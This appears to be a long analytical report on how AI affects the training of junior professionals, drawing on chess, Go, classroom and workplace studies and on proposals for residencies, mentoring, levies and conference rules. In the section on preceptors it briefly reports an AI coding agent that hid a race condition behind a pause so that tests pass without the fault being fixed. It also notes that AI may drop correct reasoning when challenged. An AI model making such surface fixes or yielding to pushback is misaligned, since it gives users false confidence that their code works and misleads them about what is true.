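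The argument that today's beginners won't be needed to check AI's work rests on the pace of AI progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures *time horizons*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Three more years at that rate would bring ten doublings and a time horizon of about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Even if progress slows a great deal, AI may well be able to check AI's work before today's beginners can.

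That is a serious argument, but a time horizon doesn't measure reliability. If a model fails at a task half the time, someone or something has to recognise the failures. Tasks with checkable answers are also the ones where computers can most easily replace a human checker. It is harder to check whether a contract will protect a client in a dispute that hasn't happened yet.

One reason to keep human experts is that they can catch rare but expensive mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in one case out of 1,000, each error costs $500,000, and a human expert would catch 60% of them. Checking then saves an average of $300 per case, so it is worth paying the expert $200 per case. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000 cases, checking saves only $30, which is less than the expert's fee. But if each error costs $10 million, checking saves $600 even at that lower error rate. Human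 checking could therefore continue in work where errors are most expensive long after it stops being worthwhile elsewhere.

The example assumes that the expert keeps catching 60% of errors even as errors become rarer. That seems optimistic, given how often experienced radiologists accepted an AI's wrong suggestions. A second AI system might also catch many of the errors for much less than $200. The human expert would then be worth paying only for the errors that both systems miss, which could be the hardest ones to find.

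Legal responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. Lawyers, accountants and doctors have to answer for what they sign, and a client can't sue a language model. Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group, that approval and adoption slow the effects of technology. AI can propose many new proteins, but none becomes a medicine until regulators approve it and doctors use it. He thinks people in Silicon Valley underestimate such obstacles because they mostly see AI used for coding, its best application.

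A law that requires a human signature doesn't ensure that the signer has any skill. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for reports they could no longer check. Legal responsibility may keep qualified people employed without giving anyone a reason to train them well, unless courts or insurers penalise careless checking. Legislators could also change who is liable once AI is clearly more accurate than the people who supervise it.

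### What the models imply if AI nears expert level

In Garicano and Rayo's model, firms stop training beginners before AI has fully caught up with experts. If AI alone produced $380,000 a year and a trained lawyer with AI produced $400,000, training would last about six months and be worth only $195,000 to the firm. A firm that spends substantial partner time on trainees would stop taking them. But each trained lawyer would add only $20,000 a year to what AI could do alone, so society would lose little for each lawyer it failed to train. The loss is larger when AI is somewhat further behind. In the last row of the table, each lawyer still adds $100,000 a year, but the firm might not train any.

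Rayo himself gave Kellogg Insight a bleaker warning, that if the gap closes across the workforce, "we start losing knowledge", and AI will have to work without advanced human expertise. Whether that matters depends on how evenly the $20,000 is spread across cases, because a lawyer might add almost nothing to 99 cases and prevent a disaster in the hundredth.

The model about mentors becomes less useful as AI improves, because it assumes that expertise passes only from person to person and that machines do only routine tasks. Under those assumptions, growth stops if automation reduces the number of novices each expert needs to one or fewer, and some novices can't find work if that number falls below one. But an AI system with an expert's tacit knowledge could teach thousands of novices at once, or make their learning unnecessary. Either would remove the dependence on human experts that causes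 the harm in the model.

Catrinescu's model implies that as AI covers more tasks, a firm trains fewer seniors but also needs fewer, so output suffers only if the supply of seniors falls faster than the need for them. The remaining danger is that a sudden change, such as a new law or a new kind of customer, creates work AI hasn't learned. A firm without its own seniors would struggle to work out what to do, though it could wait for an AI vendor to catch up if the problem is neither urgent nor specific to that firm.

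The shared-resource argument no longer holds if AI replaces experts, since underfunding training that nobody needs does no harm. But firms and beginners have to decide about training years before they will know whether that happens. A graduate might reasonably accept eight years of low pay for a secure career as an expert, but not if there is an even chance that the career will have disappeared by then. Doubt about whether human experts will be needed could therefore leave too few of them if they are needed.

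## Learners taught by AI, from chess to school mathematics

In most of the economic models in the previous section, beginners learn from human experts or from real work. If machines can also teach beginners, losing junior tasks matters less. Some of the best evidence that machines can teach comes from chess and Go, because players practise with computers but compete without them.

### Training against chess computers

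Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had practically no access to them until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay in *Training with AI* to estimate how much players learned from the computers. They followed over 20,000 players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000, mainly through their Elo ratings. A novice has a rating of about 800, and the world champion nearly 2,900.

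Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points, which made them about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The gap between the regions opened after 1977 and closed after 1989. The end of the Cold War changed much else for Soviet players, but it can't explain why the gap opened.

Eleven points is a small gain, but the researchers knew only where players lived, not who owned a chess computer. If a quarter of Western players had trained with one, for example, and nobody else had benefited, those players would have gained about 44 points on average.

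The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. They were also larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. That is encouraging for beginners whose senior colleagues have little time for them.

### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Even expert Go players seem to have learned from machines. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

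For every move a professional played, the superhuman Go program KataGo picked its best alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance and the professional's gave 49%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these gains would add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved. The move that first took a game beyond any recorded sequence improved by about 1.1 points. Such moves had been clearly worse than others before 2016, and afterwards they were almost as good.

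Players had apparently learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. When the researchers left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Play also got better between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a position the players had never seen.

All professionals gained access to the programs at around the same time, so the study has no comparison group. Something else may have contributed to the improvement, but it would have had to begin in the same two years, after decades of little change. Most of these professionals had also learned Go without AI, so although the study shows that experts can improve with AI, it doesn't show that beginners can become experts by learning with it.

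### Why these games are favourable, and why that isn't enough

Chess players can't consult a computer during tournaments, so they have a strong reason to become good without one. They find out within hours whether they won, and chess programs are now so much better than people that their evaluations of moves are nearly always right. A junior lawyer can use AI at work every day, may never find out whether a clause was any good, and can't assume the AI is right. A chess player also gains nothing by having a computer choose the moves in a practice game, because nobody needs those moves, whereas a client needs the lawyer's memo.

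Even in chess, access to a good machine doesn't ensure that people learn from it. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people for more than five years on Lichess, a free chess website where players can ask an AI to show them their mistakes after a game. Players who used this feedback appeared to improve more. But they were also more motivated, and once the researchers accounted for this, the feedback had no effect on average. Stronger players used it more often and more productively, so it widened the gap in skill.

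Gaessler and Piezunka found the opposite, with weaker players catching up. This may be because players have to choose every move against a chess computer but can click through an analysis without thinking. The Lichess result also depends on how well the researchers could separate the effect of the feedback from that of motivation.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess-club students a 12-week training program, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. The program alerted all students when a position contained an important opportunity, but didn't reveal the move. If they missed the best move, it explained that move after they had played. The students were randomly assigned to two groups, which differed only in that one had a button that showed the best move whenever they pressed it.

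Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that students without a button for AI help improved by 64%, while those with it improved by 30%. Students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. Those with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing less would have reduced the 64% improvement to about 49%, which would explain a little under half of the gap between the groups.

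The harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. The harm was smaller for more motivated students, but no smaller for advanced players than for beginners. Every student had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alerts were better than practice without AI.

### A field experiment in school mathematics

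School pupils usually have less reason than chess players to care about their unaided skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI assistants with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025).

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had a plain assistant much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had written the tutor's correct answer to each problem and its list of common mistakes.

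The table adds the estimated effects to the average scores of pupils without AI, using figures from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | No AI | Plain assistant | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The plain assistant raised practice scores by 48% and then lowered exam scores by 17%. The 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 3% to 30%, so it is fairly clear that the assistant did harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain. Pupils with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those without AI, but no better in the exam. The tutor's hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding any learning.

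Pupils with the plain assistant mostly copied from it. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked the same question, the assistant was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect on the matching exam question. Pupils who had studied that reasoning would probably have repeated the mistake in the exam. This is mildly reassuring about mis-skilling, because people who copy an AI's answers without reading its reasoning don't learn its faulty methods.

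The pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the plain assistant didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. A firm that asks its juniors whether AI helps them learn may therefore get an overly optimistic answer.

The two assistants differed both in their hints and in their access to the correct answers, which only the tutor had. The evidence of copying suggests that the hints mattered more, but the experiment didn't test the two differences separately. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which would make copying even more tempting. Teachers also had to prepare the tutor for each problem. A law firm could prepare a tutor this way for old cases, but not for a live case, because nobody knows the answer yet.

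The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting effects. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a study that covers a longer period. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their entrance exam scores fell by 18–24%, a decline that took about two years to appear in full. But students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already beginning to struggle.

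### Logic puzzles and the price of help

Copying from an assistant that is often wrong is a poor strategy even in the short run. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) simulated one that was always right. The analysis covered 124 graduates in the United States, who solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, and finally worked alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask the AI for the position of a randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

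People were randomly assigned to have no AI help, expensive help or cheap help. Those with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for those with expensive help. Between the first and last periods, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. We would expect this order if help had replaced learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests and the difference in improvement between no help and cheap help are both significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided *p* < 0.10). There is stronger evidence that people who had had cheap help were slower in the last period. They took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none, and were no more accurate.

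People who had asked for help also did worse afterwards than those who hadn't, placing 3.42 objects per minute compared with 3.86. This comparison was not randomised, so people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, and they would probably have done worse in any case.

After adjusting for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that the number of requests for help didn't predict how much people improved, but those who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more. One extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The researchers didn't assign the time alone either, and the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, but it fits what happened in the chess clubs.

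### When help builds unaided skill

Education researchers call the choice between giving help and withholding it the *assistance dilemma*, a term that *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies to AI. The chess-club experiment gives the clearest guidance, because it assigned access to solutions at random. Learners did better when they were shown only where to think than when they could also see the answer before trying.

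Other experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, tested 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts the harm to their later unaided performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. As with the six patterns of AI use among programmers, participants chose what to ask for, so weaker participants may have been more likely to ask for solutions.

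AI can also help by choosing what a learner should practise. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, all the students had a chatbot that wouldn't give them answers. Researchers randomly assigned each student either to have an algorithm choose the difficulty of the next problem or to follow a fixed order from easy to hard. Students with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. It equates this, "by some estimates", to six to nine months of extra learning, which seems high for a five-month course. The method also needs a large stock of suitable problems, which a school can write but an employer gets only as clients bring them in.

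### Learning to check without producing

If beginners could learn to check work without first learning to produce it, they would need far fewer formative tasks. People can learn from solutions they didn't write. In a 1985 experiment, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that pupils who studied worked algebra solutions later solved similar problems faster than pupils who had practised by solving problems themselves. The advantage didn't extend to problems with a different structure.

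AI can also write such solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study in which 274 participants worked on mathematics problems. Those who received ChatGPT's worked solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. The pupils in Turkey could also have studied the answers they received, but they were scored on their practice and could earn that score by copying.

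Worked solutions teach people what correct work looks like, but someone checking work also has to notice errors. In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested worked examples with planted errors. Learners who already knew the subject fairly well benefited, but weaker learners needed the researchers to point out the errors. This suggests that looking for errors works better as practice for people who already know the basics than as a way to learn them.

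Reviewing can also improve a person's own work. Kwangsu Cho and Charles MacArthur (2011) found that physics students who reviewed other students' reports later wrote better reports than students who had only read them. But the reviewers still wrote their own reports, so the study supports reviewing as an addition to writing, not a replacement for it.

Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were less likely to win after an opponent blundered, with the worst tenth of moves counted as blunders. They think this is because computers don't make the careless mistakes that tired humans do, so people who play against them get little practice in exploiting such mistakes. A junior who reads only good AI drafts may be similarly unprepared for a bad one, although the chess players may have noticed the blunder and failed to press their advantage, which is a different problem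 from missing it. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that chess training programs should blunder occasionally, much as some medical educators want to plant errors in AI-written notes.

Alenezi argues that engineering courses should teach checking explicitly, but also that "supervision without comprehension is vacuous". He bases this on other people's research and has not tested a course designed this way.

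The studies of worked examples, planted errors and reviewing all come from education, and nearly all the other evidence comes from schools, chess clubs and online experiments. Some does come from people at work, including professional Go players and the customer support agents studied by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. In that study, AI suggested replies to agents during live chats. Alenezi notes that this raised productivity by 14% on average and helped less experienced agents most. When the software went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. They saw immediately how customers responded and often dealt with the same problems, so they had much better conditions for learning than a junior lawyer or auditor usually has.

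## Proposals for training experts without routine junior work

AI can help beginners learn if it leaves the hard part to them. In a workplace, though, someone also has to hire the beginners, give them time to practise and find out what they have learned. The main proposals differ in who does this and who pays for it.

| Proposal | Who would pay | How far it has got | Loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
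| Residencies outside medicine | Firms that automate junior jobs, and foundations | Proposed; hospitals have long trained doctors this way | Posts and practice |
| Senior engineers who teach as part of the job | The employer | Proposed; nursing has a similar scheme | Mainly practice |
| Hiring more beginners | The employer | IBM and others have announced it | Posts |
| Levies and subsidies | Other employers or taxpayers | Britain has a training levy, but not one aimed at AI | Mainly posts |
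| Practice without AI, and simulated cases | The employer or the learner | Hospitals and some law firms use simulations | Practice |
| Tests of understanding | Whoever judges the work | A conference and some open-source projects require them | Practice |

### Residencies for lawyers and consultants

Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, wants other professions to copy the way American hospitals train doctors. Residents treat patients under supervision and get more independence as they improve. Under her proposal in Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, junior lawyers would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually take over cases, discussing their choices with a mentor afterwards. Junior consultants would join client presentations from their first day.

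Firms that automate entry-level jobs would pay into a shared fund for these residencies. Foundations could pay for standard curricula, and governments could place beginners in legal aid organisations or public agencies. Kinder doesn't think taxpayers should pay for white-collar training, although they pay for much of doctors' training.

That money comes largely from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare's direct payments go towards residents' pay, supervisors' salaries and administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2024*. Its indirect payments compensate hospitals for costlier care, such as the extra tests residents may order while training. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* estimates that in the financial year 2023, direct payments were $6.1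 billion, supporting about 116,000 full-time posts, and indirect payments were $15.0 billion, for about 124,000 posts. The two payments together come to roughly $173,000 per post.

Medicare calculates a hospital's direct payment by multiplying a set amount per resident by the number of residents and by Medicare's share of the hospital's inpatient days. A hypothetical hospital with 100 residents, a set amount of $120,000 and a 40% Medicare share would get $4.8 million a year. But most hospitals can't count more residents than they were training in 1996, according to *Direct Graduate Medical Education (DGME)*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The amount per resident generally isn't tied to the cost of training.

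Hospitals accept the arrangement partly because residents are useful. *Returns to Trainees in a Highly Regulated Labor Market* used Medicare records from 2014 to 2019 to compare hospitals before and after they started residencies that involve many procedures. Productivity and revenue grew by 10–20%, though not at every hospital, and those that gained made at least $2 million a year after costs. *Eliminating Residents Increases the Cost of Care*, which analysed only the University of Massachusetts' medical centre, also found that training programmes helped the hospital's finances.

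Kinder's analogy to medical residency has a problem, because hospitals get a lot of work out of their residents, even though she writes that learning is the job itself and not a side perk. A medical residency is therefore a version of the training bargain with a public subsidy added. A law resident who watches negotiations produces very little that a client would pay for, so the fund would have to cover nearly the whole cost. Supporting 100,000 residents at Medicare's rate would cost about $17 billion a year.

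A residency doesn't guarantee hands-on practice either. Medical Economics (2026) calls supervised training medicine's "built-in defense" against losing the path from novice to expert, but the surgeons in Beane's study were residents, and some got only a few minutes at the robot's controls. Medicare pays for a resident's post whether the resident operates or watches. A residency for lawyers would need its own rules about what residents get to do.

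### Senior engineers whose job includes teaching

Two Microsoft executives, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, have proposed a narrower plan that an employer could start without a new fund. Russinovich is chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and Hanselman is responsible for the company's developer community. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, they argue that coding agents make experienced engineers much faster but slow beginners down, because beginners can't yet tell when an agent is wrong.

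Russinovich and Hanselman give the example of a program that was crashing because of a *race condition*, a fault in which a program's behaviour depends on which of two operations happens first. An AI agent added a short pause, which can stop the crash in tests without fixing the fault. When an engineer objected, the agent admitted that its reasoning was flawed. But Russinovich and Hanselman point out that AI may also abandon correct reasoning when a user challenges it. A beginner therefore can't find out who is right just by objecting and seeing whether the agent changes its answer.

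They propose pairing beginners with *preceptors*, senior engineers trained to teach. LeadDev traces the idea to nursing. Each preceptor would work with three to five beginners for at least a year on real products. The beginners would help instruct the agents, find faults and review code, while the preceptor explained the judgments that experienced people usually make silently. The coding assistant would have a beginner's mode in which it asked questions before writing code, and preceptors could read the beginners' conversations with it.

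The employer pays for all this, and Russinovich and Hanselman accept that beginners will reduce a team's capacity at first. They report no trial of the programme. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article, published in *Communications of the ACM*, as a peer-reviewed opinion piece.

Research on other learners gives some support to parts of the plan. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey prevented harm but did not improve learning, so a beginner's mode may do little by itself. Most of the benefit would have to come from the preceptor. The conversation logs look more promising because they could show where a beginner is confused, which open-source mentors can no longer tell from polished code. However, a beginner who knows a senior colleague will read every question may ask the embarrassing ones elsewhere.

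It is unclear whether large technology companies want to pay for preceptor programs, which also require them to hire beginners. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) reports that entry-level hiring at 12 large firms, including Microsoft, was about 65% lower than in 2019. AI may not be the main reason, because much else has changed since then.

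### What two beginners would cost a team of ten

These figures are illustrative. Suppose a team has eight experienced engineers and two beginners, and each beginner gets five hours a week of an experienced engineer's time. That takes ten of the 320 hours the experienced engineers work each week, or about 3%. If an hour of their time produces work worth $200 and they work 46 weeks a year, the team gives up $92,000 of output a year, or $46,000 per beginner.

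At first, the beginners also cost more than they produce. The table covers one beginner over three years, based on the assumption that beginners need less teaching as they improve.

| Per beginner | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching per week | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Value of the beginner's work | $80,000 | $130,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost of employing them | $100,000 | $110,000 | $125,000 |
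| Senior output lost | $46,000 | $23,000 | $9,200 |
| Result for the firm | −$66,000 | −$3,000 | +$45,800 |

After three years, the firm has lost about $23,000 on each beginner. A fourth year like the third would turn that loss into a gain of about the same size. If the beginner leaves at the end of year three, a rival gets the benefit, which is the problem Becker described.

AI could make the teaching much more expensive. If agents doubled what a senior produces in an hour, to $400, the output lost to teaching would also double, and the firm would be about $101,000 down after three years. The engineers best placed to teach may be those whose time has become most valuable. But the beginner would presumably also produce more once trained, so the firm would have more to gain later.

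The table probably overstates the loss in one respect, because when a senior and a beginner track down a fault together, the beginner learns and the team gets the fault fixed. But the costing leaves out recruitment, AI fees and beginners who never become good at the job. A preceptor who spends five hours a week with each of three to five beginners would teach for 15 to 25 hours a week, and would need a lighter load of other work.

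### Employers that promised to hire more beginners

IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including software developers. In Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, justifies the plan by saying that firms that stop hiring beginners may later have to poach mid-level staff from competitors at a 30% premium, and then spend money getting them up to speed. On a salary of $150,000, that premium would be $45,000 a year, nearly twice the three-year loss per beginner in the first costing above.

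IBM has publicly stood by the plan. Fortune (2026) reported it again in June, and in July People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* reported that LaMoreaux had reaffirmed it days after IBM's shares fell by about 25%. This is some evidence of commitment, since a company under pressure from investors could have quietly dropped an expensive promise.

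It is much harder to tell whether IBM has hired the people. In February, Constantz reported in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that IBM had declined to disclose figures, and the company doesn't seem to have published a count since. Tripling could mean going from 300 hires to 900 or from 3,000 to 9,000. IBM's definition of "entry-level" also includes people changing careers or returning to work, some of whom may have plenty of experience.

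IBM has made a similar promise before. In the autumn of 2025, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that it would hire more graduates, and about a week later it announced thousands of job cuts, according to Fortune (2025). A firm can do both by replacing some of its experienced staff with cheaper beginners, so a promise to hire graduates is little evidence of how many experienced people will be left to teach them.

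IBM has also changed what beginners do. LaMoreaux said that new developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding and now also work on marketing, meet clients or help to build new products. These may well be better jobs, but it is less clear that they teach people to check code. In IBM's (2026) survey of 1,500 heads of human resources, 71% named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output as the most essential skill for the workforce. A developer who spends the week with clients will learn what customers want but may not learn why a program crashes. IBM's pledge therefore addresses the loss of entry-level jobs, but it could even reduce the practice beginners get.

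Dropbox is also increasing its intake of interns and graduates, by 25%, according to IMD's *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026). People Matters reports that Cognizant, an IT services company, hired 20,000 graduates and plans to take more in 2026. Cognizant is also moving to "player-coach" managers, who do the work themselves as well as coaching their teams, according to UNLEASH (2026), which makes someone responsible for teaching the graduates.

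These firms may be exceptions. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported in October that India's biggest IT companies are hiring far fewer graduates. In a Gartner survey of 110 heads of human resources, which Ellison describes for Forkast, 22% said that at least one business leader in their organisation had stopped entry-level hiring because of AI. That leader could be one manager in a company of thousands, so the figure doesn't mean that 22% of organisations had stopped hiring beginners.

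Venables (2026), in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, compares two professional services firms he came across the year before. One knew that automation could damage its supply of senior staff but was doing little about it. The other saw the same risk as nearly existential and was introducing new kinds of apprenticeship. Venables expects the first firm to have a severe shortage of talent in three to five years. He doesn't name the firms or say how the apprenticeships worked, which makes the comparison less useful as a natural experiment.

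### Levies and subsidies

If employers won't pay enough for training, governments could require them to contribute or could cover part of the cost. The case for this depends partly on why employers hired juniors. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, argues that they hired them mostly to develop future seniors. Partners often had to redo first-year lawyers' documents, and senior doctors often had to retake patient histories that residents had already taken. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, calls this work unproductive, though it helped offset the cost of training. Now that AI can do the work, firms invest less in juniors.

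Harker probably underrates the value of juniors' work. Law firms billed clients hundreds of dollars an hour for it, and hospitals earn more when they have residents. This strengthens his worry, because the more the work earned, the more money someone now has to find to replace that income.

He doubts that AI caused most of the fall in junior hiring. He cites an Economic Policy Institute finding that unemployment has risen at a similar pace among young workers without degrees, whose occupations are much less exposed to AI. A subsidy for AI-exposed professions would do little about a general slump in hiring, but it could still help if AI makes training less profitable in the long run.

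Kinder's fund would charge firms that automate entry-level jobs, but a government would struggle to identify those firms. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers can't agree on how many junior jobs AI has removed, so a tax office could hardly work out the number for one firm. A start-up that had always used AI and never employed juniors would presumably pay nothing, while an older competitor that cut its junior intake from 20 to 15 would have to pay.

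Britain's apprenticeship levy, which Kinder offers as a model, avoids this problem. Larger employers pay a small payroll charge whether or not they automate anything, and can get the money back only by spending it on approved training. For example, a 0.5% charge on a payroll of $100 million would raise $500,000 a year, enough for about three posts at Medicare's rate. But a firm might reclaim its money for courses it would have bought anyway, possibly for experienced staff. A levy meant to help beginners would have to reserve the money for them.

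A subsidy for hiring has the same weakness. If a government pays $20,000 for each junior, and a firm that would have hired 10 hires 12, the government spends $240,000 to create two extra posts, or $120,000 for each. It could pay only for hires above the firm's recent average, but then firms that had already cut their intake would qualify most easily. Such a baseline can also last for decades. Medicare's limits still reflect where residents were training in 1996.

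Neither a levy nor a subsidy ensures that beginners learn anything once they are hired. A government could also require a minimum number of hours with an experienced colleague, which inspectors could check, or a year-end test taken without AI. A test would more directly measure the learning the public is paying for, but each profession would need its own, and firms might train people mainly to pass it.

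### Practice without AI and simulated cases

Employers can respond to the loss of practice without government action. According to IMD, some firms already keep certain tasks away from AI because the work builds judgment, and they accept the inefficiency. IMD does not name the firms or give results, and it says there is "no settled model" for training juniors when AI does much of their work.

A cheaper version is to have the AI and the beginner do the same task separately. The client gets the AI's version after a senior checks it, so nobody waits for the beginner, who can then compare the two. Suppose a beginner who costs $100,000 a year spends four hours of a 40-hour week this way, and a senior spends one hour reviewing the result. At the rates used above, this costs about $19,000 a year, roughly half of it for the senior's time.

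Some beginners will use AI anyway, as programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. They may also put less effort into work that nobody needs. An employer could deal with both problems by asking beginners to explain their version aloud, or by sometimes using that version instead of the AI's when it is good enough.

Simulated cases let beginners practise on rare problems and make mistakes without hurting anyone. Surgical residents already train on simulators, and some law firms now give juniors paid time to work on simulated matters. But as Bainbridge pointed out, the people who build a simulator can't include faults they haven't thought of.

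How serious this is depends on the simulator. The simplest kind presents faults from a fixed list, such as a valuation with too high a growth rate. A better one calculates how the parts of a system affect one another, so it can produce combinations that nobody wrote down, such as two small errors that cancel out until one is corrected. But it can't produce a fault that breaks its own assumptions. If its designers assumed that a supplier always sends prices in dollars, trainees will never get a file that has switched to euros.

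However, simulators can provide plenty of faults that are new to the trainee, even if others have seen them before. Trainees can use these to practise general habits: saying what they expect before they look, noticing when something doesn't fit, testing one explanation at a time, and stopping the process safely if they can't find the cause. An employer could check whether these habits carry over to unfamiliar faults by keeping some kinds of fault only for the test. The check would be imperfect, because the test would contain only faults that somebody had thought of.

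Old cases make good training material because they include faults that nobody foresaw. A software company can restore a program to the state it was in just before a serious bug was discovered, give a beginner the first customer complaints and ask what is wrong. AccComp could do the same with the balance sheets that its accountants couldn't explain after they lost their depreciation software.

Some of the practice cases should contain no errors. A trainee who knows there is an error will keep searching until they find it, whereas someone who checks AI output at work may see fifty good drafts before a bad one. Exercises in which every draft contains an error teach people to find errors, but not to stay alert when errors are rare.

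### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

Beginners have more reason to do this kind of practice if someone will test their understanding. Some open-source projects already require contributors to explain their code. Theoretical computer scientists are now trying something similar with research papers, because AI can produce a result that its authors don't fully understand.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work, nobody may submit more than five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

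Submissions roughly doubled despite the rules, from about 800 at each of the previous two meetings to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 as of November 2026. There might have been more without the limit of five. If each video lasted 20 minutes, watching all of them once would take 555 hours, so reviewers may have to watch only those for papers they have doubts about.

A video is also a fairly easy test, because an author can rehearse it or read out an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary. Public submissions may put more pressure on authors, since colleagues can ask them about the paper later. The conference's rules are in effect, but it is too early to know whether they have helped anyone understand their work better.

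*How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty for a stricter test of job candidates. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The proposal is so far only an appeal. If adopted, it would remove much of the reward for producing many papers with AI, and a committee that reads three papers has time to ask hard questions about each.

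The cut-off date is harder on beginners. Someone who had published ten papers by June 2026 can show all ten and add three more, while a student who started that autumn can never show more than three. The committee has a reason to count the older papers, because they are better evidence of what a person can do without much help from AI. But the student will then depend more on the questioning, and a committee that skips it will have little other evidence of the student's ability.

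A firm could use the same method when deciding on promotions, which otherwise tend to reward finished work. Two seniors could spend two hours asking a junior about three recent pieces of work, including what would have to change if the facts were different. At $200 an hour, that would cost $800 for each candidate. The interviews wouldn't create any posts, and a single one would teach the junior very little. But a junior who knew it was coming would have a reason to work through some problems alone, and the firm would find out that a junior lacked practice before promoting them to check other people's work.
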